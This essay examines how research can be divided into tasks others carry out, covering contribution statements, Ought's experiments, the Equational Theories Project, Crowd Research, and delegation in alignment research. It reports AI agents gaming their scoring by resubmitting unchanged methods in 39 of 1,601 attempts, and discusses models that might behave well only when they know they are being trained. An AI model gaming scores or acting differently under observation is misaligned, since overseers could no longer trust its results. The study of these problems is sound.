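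*Documenting contributions to scholarly articles using CRediT and tenzing* argues that readers may also give too much credit to a well-known senior author when nobody says who did what. A contribution statement could help a student with few other papers get due credit. The 2017 survey suggests that it would help only to a limited extent, since readers still judged credit by author order. But that survey predates most of CRediT's growth, and readers might rely on statements more once they are common and uniform.

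Some of the survey's respondents worried that more detailed statements would damage teamwork. A team that had avoided discussing who did most of the analysis would have to do so just before submission. But disputes are already common. Maddi and Teixeira da Silva cite a survey of more than 8,000 researchers in which nearly half had encountered disagreements over who should be an author. In another survey, of 752 scholars, nearly one in four had clashed with an advisor over credit as students. Teams might prevent some of these disputes by discussing roles at the start of a project, which they can do whether or not the journal asks for a statement.

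Solen and colleagues recommend that journals in visualization and human-computer interaction offer flexible templates for contribution statements and exempt the statements from page limits, but not require them. The standard roles fit their field poorly, and they also worry that statements can cause conflict or become a chore. Hosseini and colleagues, several of whom help run CRediT, doubt that any single list could suit every field. They have added examples of tasks to each role instead of adding roles. Letting authors use their own words would solve the poor fit, but statements would again be hard to use because they wouldn't be uniform. A reasonable compromise would be to require the standard roles and add an optional line for anything they miss.

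Authors might also report their roles less honestly if universities start counting roles in promotion decisions, because they would then have a reason to claim as many as possible. A pilot project by the UK Reproducibility Network (UKRN) recommended wider use of CRediT but also efforts to limit this kind of gaming. Recording who led each activity and who supported it would make inflated claims easier to spot, because a paper with six leaders of the same analysis would look odd, but it would also give teams another source of disagreement.

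## Research projects deliberately split into small tasks

Teams usually divide their work as they go along, so it is hard to tell how much further they could have divided it. A few projects have tested this by cutting a problem into small tasks and giving them to people who had not planned the whole project. The nonprofit Ought divided up puzzles and reading questions, the mathematician Terence Tao divided up 22 million questions in algebra, and a group of computer scientists divided up research projects for novices. None ran a controlled comparison with undivided teams, but their reports describe in detail how well the pieces fitted together.

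### Ten minutes on a stranger's problem

Ought studied factored cognition, which it described as breaking the thinking behind a difficult question into small pieces for people "who don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018). It hoped people could eventually use this method to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Nobody has to understand all of a long argument if people can check it one small step at a time.

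In an experiment called Relay, each participant spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, then passed their notes and code to the next person. Ought's December 2018 update reports that 98 people signed up, took 281 turns (about 47 hours of work) on 40 problems, and solved four of them.

The low success rate is weak evidence against dividing the work, because the problems got an average of only seven turns each and some participants could not have solved them alone with unlimited time. The participants' difficulties are more informative. At first, people tried to get as far as they could in their ten minutes, and they needed several attempts to learn that it was better to leave the problem in good order for the next person. Strangers earlier in the chain sometimes introduced bugs, so participants couldn't be sure the work they received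 was correct. It seemed to help when people wrote tests for parts of the solution, restated the problem more simply, and kept a list of next steps. In effect, they were using part of their time to specify tasks for each other.

A second experiment, Mosaic, arranged the work as a tree. A participant who received a question could answer it or break it into subquestions, which other people answered separately. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants usually had 90 seconds per piece. Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

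Even handing out the pieces was harder than expected, so Ought used software instead of a person, as it had originally planned. To shorten the sessions, Ought also added "oracles", people with full background information who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least interesting as tests of decomposition.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and had them judge other people's answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking is often easier than solving, and that splitting up any interesting task had required extremely large trees of subtasks. A judge who could read only 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who could also ask questions before deciding which expert's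 answer was honest.

These trees also became very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but concluded that a few people would have to concentrate on developing them. Deciding how to split the problem was therefore a research project in itself, which occasional participants were poorly placed to do.

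Ought (2020) then tried something much simpler. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with quotations or with subclaims backed by their own quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The group accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step.

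Ought analyzed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments, including some on shorter versions of the arguments. They often disagreed, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. The best rule Ought could find afterward rejected a step if almost any judge was very doubtful about it. With that rule, the group accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones, and was right 69% of the time. Under another reasonable rule, the group was right just under 60% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, and with so few arguments, the difference between that and just under 60% could easily be luck.

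One problem is that errors accumulate. If judges accept a sound step 80% of the time, and their mistakes on different steps are unrelated, they will accept a true claim that depends on four sound steps only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The arguments with subclaims had 4.2 steps on average. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but having more of them gives judges more chances to reject a good argument.

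Some evidence also doesn't fit into a small piece. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the characters were immature adults, since one was a college graduate. But the clues were scattered through the text, and the second expert couldn't find a short quotation to correct the impression. Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing, which contributed to eight of the nine cases where they accepted a false claim under the second rule.

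Under the same rule, the group rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the tasks and built the arguments also contributed substantially to eight of these rejections, and some of the claims were not clearly true in the first place. Better judges would not have fixed either problem.

### Twenty-two million questions about algebra

Large collaborations are rare in mathematics. Tao (2025) attributes this to high barriers to entry, the demand for completely rigorous proofs, and ways of working that don't scale. If 50 strangers each contribute part of a proof, someone normally has to check every part. The Equational Theories Project tried to avoid this by having contributors write their proofs in Lean, a programming language, so that a computer could check them.

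The project concerned magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two of its elements into one. Magmas can obey laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x (order doesn't matter) or x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z (grouping doesn't matter). The project's goal was to determine, for each pair of laws, whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. A single counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no. Averaging two numbers, for instance, obeys the first law above but not the second, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 = 0 ◇ 4 = 2, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) = 0 ◇ 2 = 1.

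Tao (2024) had some initial proofs about 11 laws when he invited people to join the project in *Proposing a universal algebra exploration using Lean*. The full project covered all 4,694 laws that use the operation up to four times, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions about whether one law implies another. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that more than 50 people contributed and that they answered the last question on 14 April 2025, less than seven months after the launch. About 37% of the implications were true and 63% false.

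Most of the 22 million answers could be derived from others, so people did not have to work on each one separately. If law A implies B and B implies C, for example, then A implies C. Lean checked about 598,000 implications and refutations directly, less than 3% of the total, and other programs derived the rest. Computers also produced most of the direct answers. A search through every magma with up to four elements found 524 that together refuted 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. Contributors worked mostly on techniques that could settle many cases, and on the cases those techniques could not settle. Perhaps two dozen refutations needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several people several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

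A task usually began as a discussion on the project's chat forum. An organizer then posted it on GitHub, and a contributor claimed it by leaving a comment. Software let only one person claim each task at a time, and anyone who got stuck could give it back. When the contributor submitted a solution, the software tested it in Lean, and an organizer or other reviewer looked at it before adding it to the project. In an earlier Lean project, Tao had tracked the claims himself, which took a lot of time.

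A contributor needed some abstract algebra and one useful technique, and could ignore most of what the others were doing. Seven of the paper's 34 authors list no institution. But some tasks came without a method. The project had added questions about finite magmas as a second goal, and in *FINITE*, Tao (2024) opened a discussion of the last one still unresolved. He stated the question, wrote that "we know remarkably little about this equation", and summarized what two other people had found. Contributors knew what would count as an answer but not how to get one, and the question was still open when Bolan and colleagues reported on the project in December 2025.

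### How far automatic checking can replace supervision

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which verifies that each step follows from what came before. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to trust the contributor, or even follow the proof, to know that it establishes the stated theorem. This was useful because many of the informal proofs contained serious errors. Marco Petracci, a participant who wrote his master's thesis on the project, found that putting one proof into Lean exposed mistakes in the informal version.

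Automatic checking also lets a project accept work from almost any person or program. Tao and Damek Davis have since announced a follow-up competition, the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, the first stage asked AI models only for yes-or-no answers. In the second, each answer must include a proof or counterexample that Lean can check without a human judge.

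But Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is the one someone meant to state. If an organizer mistypes a law, Lean will accept a correct proof about the wrong law. It also didn't check the scripts that listed open questions, so an error in one of them could have misdirected contributors. The organizers had to review the definitions and code, repair the software, welcome newcomers and help people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare this role to that of a principal investigator and senior postdocs on a large experiment. They also regret starting with too few maintainers. For instance, contributors developed a theory of free magmas before realizing that Lean's standard library already contained the concept, and by then switching didn't seem worth the effort.

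Lean therefore replaced much of the work of checking proofs but little of the work of deciding what to prove. The savings also depended on the subject. Tao had chosen a problem that suited computers and crowds, with a definite end and a precise count of what remained. Most laboratory experiments have neither, and no program can check whether an experiment tested the right thing.

### A thousand students and one investigator

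Crowd Research tried to give novices open-ended research instead of fixed questions. Bernstein (2017), a Stanford computer scientist who led one of its projects, argued that what makes crowdsourcing powerful also keeps it from reaching complex, open-ended goals, and that crowds should work more like organizations than algorithms. *Crowd Research* (Vaish, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) reports on three projects that enrolled 1,697 people from 62 countries over two years. Their median age was 21, and almost three-quarters were undergraduates or had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification.

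Each week the principal investigator set one or more goals, which typically took five to ten hours. A goal might be to interview people who did paid online tasks, propose an experiment or write part of a program. Participants worked alone or in teams, then read and voted on each other's submissions. The investigator and two part-time assistants looked mainly at the submissions with the most votes, discussed them in a video meeting and set the next goals. Unlike Ought's judges, participants could see the whole project, and they got readings and lectures when they lacked background.

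This cycle suited work that many people could do in parallel, such as proposing ideas. It worked less well for tasks in which people had to produce one thing together, so the investigator put a volunteer in charge of each of these tasks for the week. These volunteers divided up the work, called meetings and made decisions. They gradually took over much of the assistants' work.

The investigators spent only about two hours a week on a project, and more near deadlines, but many dropped out. In a project to build a marketplace for online work, only 15% of those who signed up were still active after ten weeks. The most common reason for leaving was being unable to catch up after exams. Vaish and colleagues advise giving the same task to several people or reassigning it when someone misses a deadline.

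The three projects had quite different results.

| Project | How the work began | Published by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online work marketplace | Participants interviewed workers and developed ideas together | Two full papers with 37 and 28 authors; a poster with 70 |
| Computer vision | Teams made competing proposals and the investigator chose one | A poster with 54 authors |
| Wisdom of crowds | Participants collected studies, then wrote 20 questions on each of 50 subjects | A poster with 60 authors |

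The wisdom-of-crowds project had the most clearly specified tasks, because the investigator supplied a template for the questions. Participants found 144 papers and prepared material for a very large experiment, but a small, highly motivated team wrote the software to run it. The final paper was still in preparation in 2017. In the computer vision project, many people became discouraged when the investigator chose another team's proposal. The project stopped after the poster, when the investigator went on sabbatical.

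The marketplace group submitted a paper with 50 authors, which reviewers rejected mainly because it covered too many lines of research. The group then split the material into separate papers. Vaish and colleagues traced the ideas behind the two published papers to participants' suggestions from the first weeks. On one paper, participants made 84% of the edits and the investigator made 16%, about the same as when he wrote with his doctoral students. His edits were mostly in the introduction and other sections that frame the argument. He also chose which ideas to bring back to the group, so he still partly directed the research.

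### Letting the crowd assign credit

No investigator could know what hundreds of people had contributed, so participants decided the order of authors themselves. Each had 100 points to divide privately among the others. An algorithm based on PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, then gave more weight to points from people who had received a lot of credit. It repeatedly recalculated each person's score as

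score of i = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ (score of p × share of p's points given to i),

where N is the number of participants, the sum covers everyone who gave points, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose two people with scores of 0.02 each give Maria 50 points. This adds 0.85 × (0.02 × ½ + 0.02 × ½) = 0.017 to her score. If one person with a score of 0.10 gives 50 points to Tom, it adds 0.85 × 0.10 × ½ = 0.0425. Tom gains two and a half times as much from half as many points.

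The method was meant to limit the benefit of trading points within a small group. In one case, the members of a large team gave nearly all their points to their leader. A simple count would have made the leader second author, but the algorithm ranked him or her lower. It also rewarded chat messages less, and code and leadership more, than a simple count would have. The investigator and the volunteer leaders then chose the minimum score for authorship. On one paper, 36 of the 77 people still active became authors, and the rest were named in the acknowledgments.

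Most participants who answered a survey thought the author order was accurate. But people at every position complained that they should have been higher, and some resented latecomers who talked a lot just before the deadline and got onto the author list. The system relieved the investigator of judging everyone's work, but the investigator still had to help settle arguments about the order.

### Conditions that recur

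The table compares how the three efforts organized their tasks.

| | Ought | Equational Theories Project | Crowd Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the tasks | Earlier participants, or experts who had read the whole text | Organizers, often after a contributor's suggestion | The investigator, with volunteers dividing up joint work |
| How people checked success | Known answers, or the experts' own verdict | Lean, followed by human review | Participants' votes, then the investigator's judgment |
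| Context a worker needed | As little as possible, and often more than they had | Basic algebra and one technique | An overview of the project and some training |
| What stayed with the leaders | Choosing the questions and the way to split them | Definitions, the task list, software and reviews | Weekly goals, the choice of ideas and the cut-off for authorship |

Tasks were easier to combine when people could check each one separately. Relay's players could check a final answer but not the code they had inherited. The algebra project had a test for every piece. Crowd Research had only votes and the investigator's opinion, which could identify promising ideas but could not show that a result was correct.

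The successful projects could also tolerate failures. An unsolved question about magmas did not affect the millions of other answers, and if ten students proposed experiments, the investigator needed only one good proposal. In Ought's film reviews, by contrast, one rejected step was enough to make the whole argument fail.

In both of the larger projects, someone who understood the whole project kept revising the task list as results came in. This fits von Hippel's advice to divide novel projects as they unfold. So leaders can't write all the tasks at the start and leave, which is relevant to alignment projects that senior researchers hand to junior ones.

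These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the projects differed in subject, in the skill of their participants and in how long people stayed. Ought also withheld context to test an extreme case, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary delegation, where a worker can read the whole proposal and ask questions.

Failed attempts are probably underrepresented too, because people have less reason to write about them. Ought was unusually open about its difficulties, but even its fuller account of Relay appeared only in July 2020, a year and a half after the first results, according to GreaterWrong's *Ought* page. In the only comment under Owain Evans's forum post about the film-review experiment, a reader asked what had happened to Ought's planned follow-up studies. The computer vision project might have left only a poster if it had not been written up in the same report as a more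 successful project.

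## Which parts of alignment research can be specified in advance

No program can check most alignment research as thoroughly as Lean checked the proofs in the Equational Theories Project. But a junior researcher may not need a perfect check to work alone for a few weeks, and some parts of an alignment project can be checked much more thoroughly than others.

### Four tests of a specified task

A research lead can hand over a task and mostly leave it alone if it has:

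1. a stated goal, so that the contributor knows what to deliver ("write 500 biology questions in this format", not "see how the model does at biology");
2. a stated check, so that someone can tell whether the work succeeded without asking for the lead's opinion;
3. limited context, so that the contributor can start after a short briefing;
4. few dependencies, so that other people's results don't keep changing the work.

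A task can pass all four tests and still be very hard, like the unsolved question about finite magmas. Missing context is easier to fix than a missing check, because a lead can write a better briefing but can't write down a check that nobody has thought of.

### A worked project

Language models sometimes drop a correct answer because the user prefers a wrong one, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a lead wants to know whether training a model not to do this on science questions also stops the behavior on other questions.

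The lead must first decide which behavior to study, because an instruction to "study sycophancy" could refer to more than one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text deferred to claims in the prompt. Giving up an answer after the user objected was largely absent from those models but appeared in every model with further training. A fix for one behavior might therefore not affect the other.

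The lead also has to decide what counts as "other questions". Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had to decide this for sycophancy and nine other problems. They required each final test to involve the same mechanism as the tests used during development, but with a new subject, scenario or format. For sycophancy, they chose conversations in which the user keeps pushing back. Yao and colleagues' results make it debatable whether such conversations involve the same mechanism as a prompt that states the user's opinion once, so the written rule narrowed the choice but didn't settle it.

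Building the data is much easier to delegate. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Alex Irpan and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from three public collections and wrote a second version of each, in which the user favors a wrong answer (such as 5 for 2 + 2). One of their methods trains the model to answer the second version as it answered the first. A lead could ask a team of ten to write 2,000 such pairs in total, then use a script to check that the favored answer is always wrong and that no test questions are included.

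All 2,000 pairs could pass that check and still spoil the experiment. If the user is always wrong, the model may simply learn to contradict users. One researcher who proposed a method for Chen and colleagues' study, on the related problem of deception, planned to avoid this by including examples in which the pressure favors the truth, about a quarter as many as in the main set. Irpan and colleagues warn of another problem, that reusing answers from an older, weaker model can reduce the new model's abilities. A contributor who didn't know this might use a ready-made dataset to save time.

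Training is simple to specify once the data exist and the lead has chosen the model, the method and the number of runs. Measuring is too, though the formula contains decisions of its own. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (best possible score − score before).

Suppose the model resists wrong suggestions on 60% of both science and history questions before training, and on 80% and 65% afterward. It has closed 50% of the gap to 100% in science and 12.5% in history. The ordinary average of these improvements is about 31%, while the geometric mean (the square root of 0.5 × 0.125) is 25%. If history had not improved at all, the ordinary average would still be 25%, but the geometric mean would be zero. Anyone can calculate either number, but choosing between them means deciding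 what counts as success. Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it rewards methods that improve every test.

The lead must also decide how large a side effect would matter. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the method they reported lowered the model's instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten passed because, with the number of test questions they used, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to be statistically significant.

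Interpreting the results is the hardest part to specify. If the trained model also resists wrong suggestions about history, it may have learned to rely on its stored knowledge, or to discount any answer the user favors. Testing it with users who favor the right answer would help distinguish these explanations, but someone has to think of that test, and the team may need to change the data after seeing the result. Writing the paper also depends on the interpretation, although a contributor can draft the methods section and prepare the figures.

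The table roughly grades the six activities.

| Activity | Goal | Check | Limited context | Few dependencies | What the lead must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | No | No | No | No | Which behavior to study and what counts as carrying over |
| Building data | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Which controls to include and whose answers to train on |
| Training | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Needs the data | Model, method and number of runs |
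| Measuring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs the trained model | Which tests to use, how to combine them and what size of effect matters |
| Interpreting | Partly | No | No | No | What else could explain the result and what to try next |
| Writing | Partly | Partly | No | No | What the paper claims |

Contributors could do the middle of the project without constant direction, but how much time this saves the lead depends on how long the lead spends on the decisions around it. If the project takes 400 hours and the lead's share is 40, the lead could direct ten such projects in the time it would take to do one alone. If writing instructions, checking work and dealing with surprises bring the lead's share to 200 hours, the lead could direct only two.

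Writing good instructions also takes some hands-on work. Before accepting a test, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses, partly to check that the model was showing the behavior being tested and had not misunderstood the question.

### Choosing a method can be a specified task too

Chen and colleagues gave their tasks to AI agents. Each agent's briefing described the behavior to fix, named the tests, gave the model's current scores and listed forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agents chose their own training methods. On all ten problems, the method that scored best on the known tests also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

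The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that began with a method proposed by an experienced safety researcher and in another 30 where they chose their own direction. Contribution statements usually class the choice of method as conceptual work, but here the agents could make that choice without a lead, because an agent could train a model in about half an hour and get a score from a separate program.

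A junior researcher might not do as well with the same briefing. The agents' best result on each problem came from roughly 150 scored attempts, and someone who can make only five has to choose them more carefully. The agents could also read each other's results. In a single comparison on sycophancy, they closed 23% of the gap with this access and 17% without it, so even people with separate tasks may benefit from talking to each other.

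Humans had still chosen and inspected the tests, which was important because when the agents worked toward only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic researchers concluded from another experiment with automated researchers that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists designing such tests as a separate research area in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*.

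### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

The sycophancy project is empirical alignment research, because experiments can test its conclusions. In conceptual alignment research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people check a result mainly by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include working out how an advanced AI might come to deceive its developers and whether an overall safety plan leaves something out.

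The distinction between empirical and conceptual research depends on how people can check a result, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Interpreting the sycophancy results is conceptual work, but it counts as empirical research because another experiment could test the interpretation. Relativity required a conceptual advance too, but physicists could test its predictions. Conceptual research, almost by definition, has no check that can be stated in advance. People have also settled disagreements much more reliably in physics than in philosophy, so a lead has less reason to trust their own approval of a conceptual argument.

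The parts of alignment research that can be specified in advance can change over time. Training AIs by having them debate each other began as a theoretical proposal, and researchers could run meaningful experiments on it only after models improved.

Ordinary experiments also rely on conceptual insight. Suppose one laboratory finds that brain cells reabsorb a chemical in about 1 millisecond, and another finds 10. Repeating both experiments won't help if the first laboratory actually measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells, rather than how quickly the cells reabsorbed it. Once someone suspects this, a new experiment can settle it, so the problem is still empirical. But there is a limit to how well a lead can delegate the search for such mistakes. The lead can usually verify a reported mistake, but a report that there are none is much harder to verify.

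Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, add that tasks that seem to have clear goals often involve hidden judgments. Someone who tests a model for dangerous behavior has to decide what to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret what it does. An AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so people may need less written instruction than AI agents to avoid such mistakes.

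### The case that much of the work divides well

The argument for giving each lead several contributors has four premises:

1. Experiments on current models can teach researchers how to align more capable ones.
2. Most of the hours in these experiments go into tasks that a lead can specify.
3. Many more people can do those tasks than can choose good projects.
4. Specifying and checking the tasks takes a lead less time than doing them.

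Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made an early version of this argument in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She proposed taking a model that might already contain more knowledge of a subject such as health than its users have, and finding ways to get the best advice it could produce. Most of the work would be programming, managing paid human raters and solving practical problems. A lead researcher would supply the "taste", and others could work under that person with fairly good feedback. Cotra guessed that a strong software engineer could retrain for this work in six to 12 months. By contrast, she called conceptual research "foggy" and very hard to make progress on without a particular kind of inspiration.

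Cotra also suggested sandwiching, a way to create a check when the model knows more than its supervisors. Researchers could train a model to write short programs using feedback from expert programmers, then try to match its performance using only feedback from people who can't code. The expert-trained model shows how well the non-programmers should be able to do. The non-programmers stand in for future humans supervising an AI that understands more than they do.

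One objection to the premise about current models is that a future AI might behave well during training only because it knows it is being trained, and experiments on weaker models might never reveal this. Cotra accepted this as a weakness of her proposal, but expected milder versions of the problem to appear first, when researchers could still study them safely. She also doubted that any equally practical kind of research addressed the problem directly. That is a good reason to do the experiments, though it offers little evidence that they will be enough.

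The premise about hours is plausible because much of the sycophancy project is data, training and measurement, but contribution statements can't confirm it. It may also become less true as tools get faster. If an AI agent does the coding in an afternoon, decisions take up a larger share of the hours.

Cotra's argument was about experiments, but UK AISI has tried to divide theoretical research too. Its alignment team starts with a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe, and looks for the gaps. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* works through an example based on debate, in which two AIs argue and honesty should be the winning strategy. The safety case needs a proof that honesty wins when both AIs play as well as possible, and evidence that training has made them play that well. That evidence could be misleading if a model avoids certain behaviors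 during training, because training would then never change them.

Pfau suggests that mathematicians could look for training methods that rule this out, while other researchers search inside models for inputs that trigger bad behavior. The two groups can work separately, and many attempts can fail as long as one succeeds.

UK AISI also restates problems so that people from other fields can work on them without understanding the whole safety case. For example, human judges make mistakes when they rate an AI's answers, and training can build those mistakes into the AI. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* presents this to psychologists as the problem of designing evaluations that reduce the effects of bias and limited attention. A theorist can instead assume that judges are wrong about some unknown fraction ε of questions, chosen in the most damaging way. The theorist then tries to design a debate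 that detects when those errors could reverse the outcome and reports that it is uncertain.

UK AISI thinks most of the open questions from its debate sketch are like this, and that ten times as many theorists could work on problems the field has already stated. But it says that connections between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot, and that many problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on. Both can be true if stating a problem is most of the difficult work. Another contributor can then take over, but only as long as the assumptions in the problem statement hold. For example, UK AISI wants some researchers to design debates on the assumption that others will find a way to locate bad inputs. If nobody does, much of the first group's work may be useless.

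### The case that the central problems resist division

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. The problem that matters most is how to design an AI far more capable than people that still does what they want.
2. Nobody yet knows how to state the central questions of that problem.
3. A lead can't specify a task to answer a question that nobody can state.
4. People who look for specified tasks will therefore end up working on less important questions.

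In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, the researcher TsviBT argues that newcomers have to find their own path because basic questions, such as what values are, have received little serious attention and "there's no list" of the important problems. TsviBT therefore thinks mentors should keep their advice abstract, like a climbing coach who suggests trying a wider variety of moves rather than saying where to put a foot.

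TsviBT also advises beginners to invent complete proposals for a safe AI and find out why they fail, before working on components. This is a serious argument against dividing the work early. Someone responsible for one component can always assume that another component will handle the hardest part, and if everyone does this, nobody works on the hardest part.

The advice comes from about a decade of trying to solve the problem, but TsviBT gives no evidence for it and doesn't know whether the mentoring worked. In the comments, another reader pointed to recent experiments, including some on how training that rewards cheating can misalign a model. TsviBT replied that such work helps people understand the risks, but compared most of it to drawing better pictures of the Moon when the goal is to go there. TsviBT said some research on how models work internally was more like learning to grind stone,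 which might eventually lead to telescopes.

The telescope comparison partly answers the objection. Experiments that give researchers better instruments and concepts may help someone state a question that is too vague today, as happened with debate. But a lead still may not be able to specify every step in advance, and too few people may work on questions that still have no clear statement. TsviBT expects those questions to attract less funding, fewer mentors and fewer jobs.

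Even in empirical research, a clear metric can lead people to work on the wrong questions. Suppose a method for explaining a model's internal workings accounts for 50% of some behavior, and a contributor raises this to 60%. The task had a goal and a way to check the result, and the contributor succeeded. But if safety depends on the last 1%, where a rare and dangerous behavior might be hidden, the improvement may be worth very little.

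Bowkis and colleagues worry about what happens when someone combines the results. If three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in an AI, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000. But if half of each study's risk comes from a shared assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three miss the flaw is about 5%, or 50 times higher. Even if every contributor did a good job and estimated their own study's uncertainty correctly, someone still has to notice what the studies have in common.

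Bowkis and colleagues write that dividing such a judgment into smaller ones could still help, as long as people find the smaller ones easier to get right. They consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. Ought's experiments with film reviews are a reason for caution.

Some research is also serial, meaning that people must answer one question before they can make progress on the next. Much theoretical work on what intelligence is, or how an AI represents the world, seems serial. Many experiments on monitoring models or describing their behavior are parallel, because a new team can start without waiting for the others. Twenty people could finish 20 two-week tasks in two weeks if the tasks are parallel, but serial tasks would take 40 weeks however many people joined.

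The length of each task also matters. Building 20 good datasets is highly parallel work, but each may take weeks, and a contributor who misunderstands the instructions on the first day could waste most of that time. Short tasks let the lead catch the mistake earlier. If the tasks are long and must be done in sequence, extra contributors help very little, and the lead might do better to work closely with one junior researcher who is learning to choose the next question.

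## What happened when alignment tasks were handed to others

Several organizations have tried to hand alignment research to others who hadn't planned it, including beginners, strangers on the internet and, more recently, AI agents. None of these attempts had a comparison group, and most accounts of them come from the organizers.

### Leads and contributors

People who work on alignment often distinguish jobs by who chooses the project. Shah (2021) called the two roles research lead and research helper in *FAQ*, a page of career advice. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith (2022) copied most of Shah's descriptions but used the term research contributor instead of research helper. Organizations expect leads to add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors by carrying out projects quickly.

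The table lists what Rogers-Smith thinks each job requires. Research taste is the ability to recognize a promising direction, choose a project of the right size and set priorities without constant guidance.

| Role | Main work | Research taste | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical lead | Proposes and leads experiments on current models | Strong | Moderate |
| Empirical contributor | Carries out experiments that others proposed | Moderate | Strong |
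| Theoretical lead | Proposes and leads projects that consist mostly of thinking and writing | Extremely strong | A little, if any |
| Theoretical contributor | Rare; Rogers-Smith knew of such jobs at only one organization in May 2022 | – | – |

Rogers-Smith doesn't think anyone can fully separate choosing a project from carrying it out, so even an empirical contributor needs some research taste. A contributor who gets a strange result, for example, has to decide whether to repeat the experiment, look for a bug or interrupt the lead. Theoretical contributor jobs were scarce, perhaps because conceptual work is hard to specify, though there were also few theoretical teams to offer them.

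Job titles don't always reflect the distinction. In 2022, DeepMind had separate research scientists and research engineers and required a PhD only for the scientists, but engineers could lead a project if they convinced their manager and collaborators that it was worth doing. Anthropic called everyone a member of technical staff.

Contributors seem to be much easier to find than leads. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says strong software engineers could apply for empirical contributor jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning. According to Kidd's *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), programming bootcamps can train contributors at scale because they rely on ordinary machine-learning tutors, who are plentiful, rather than on alignment researchers. Kidd thinks that more contributors help a project finish sooner, but that the field needs more leads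 to run more projects at once.

The evidence from Kidd, who helps run the MATS fellowship for aspiring AI safety researchers, is mostly anecdotal. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after a long hiring freeze, hired five people as soon as one particular researcher joined. Kidd presented these claims as points for discussion, not as the results of a study.

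### A shortage of supervisors

More recent interviews support this. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They said many talented junior researchers wanted to enter the field, but there were too few senior people to supervise them, even where there was money to hire. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring suffers, so organizations mostly look for people who need little supervision. They rely heavily on references from researchers they trust, which are more informative than interviews or even publications. Some larger organizations had room to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

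This was a small set of interviews, and MATS chose the organizations. Teichman summarized his impressions without counting how many people held each view. MATS has an interest in the subject, since it trains junior researchers and asked for donations in the same report. However, I am a little more inclined to believe the finding that supervisors are scarce, because it is awkward for a program that produces more people to supervise.

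The interviews can't show why supervision takes so much senior time. Some leads may have clear tasks in mind but no time to write them down. Better templates or an assistant could help them. Others may have projects that keep raising new questions, so no set of instructions would free them for long.

Organizations still want contributors. Technical teams strongly preferred what MATS calls Iterators, who quickly run experiments within an established line of research. But a majority expected AI to do more of this work within two years, making Connectors, who start new lines of research, more valuable. A reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up and was told that MATS hadn't specifically checked.

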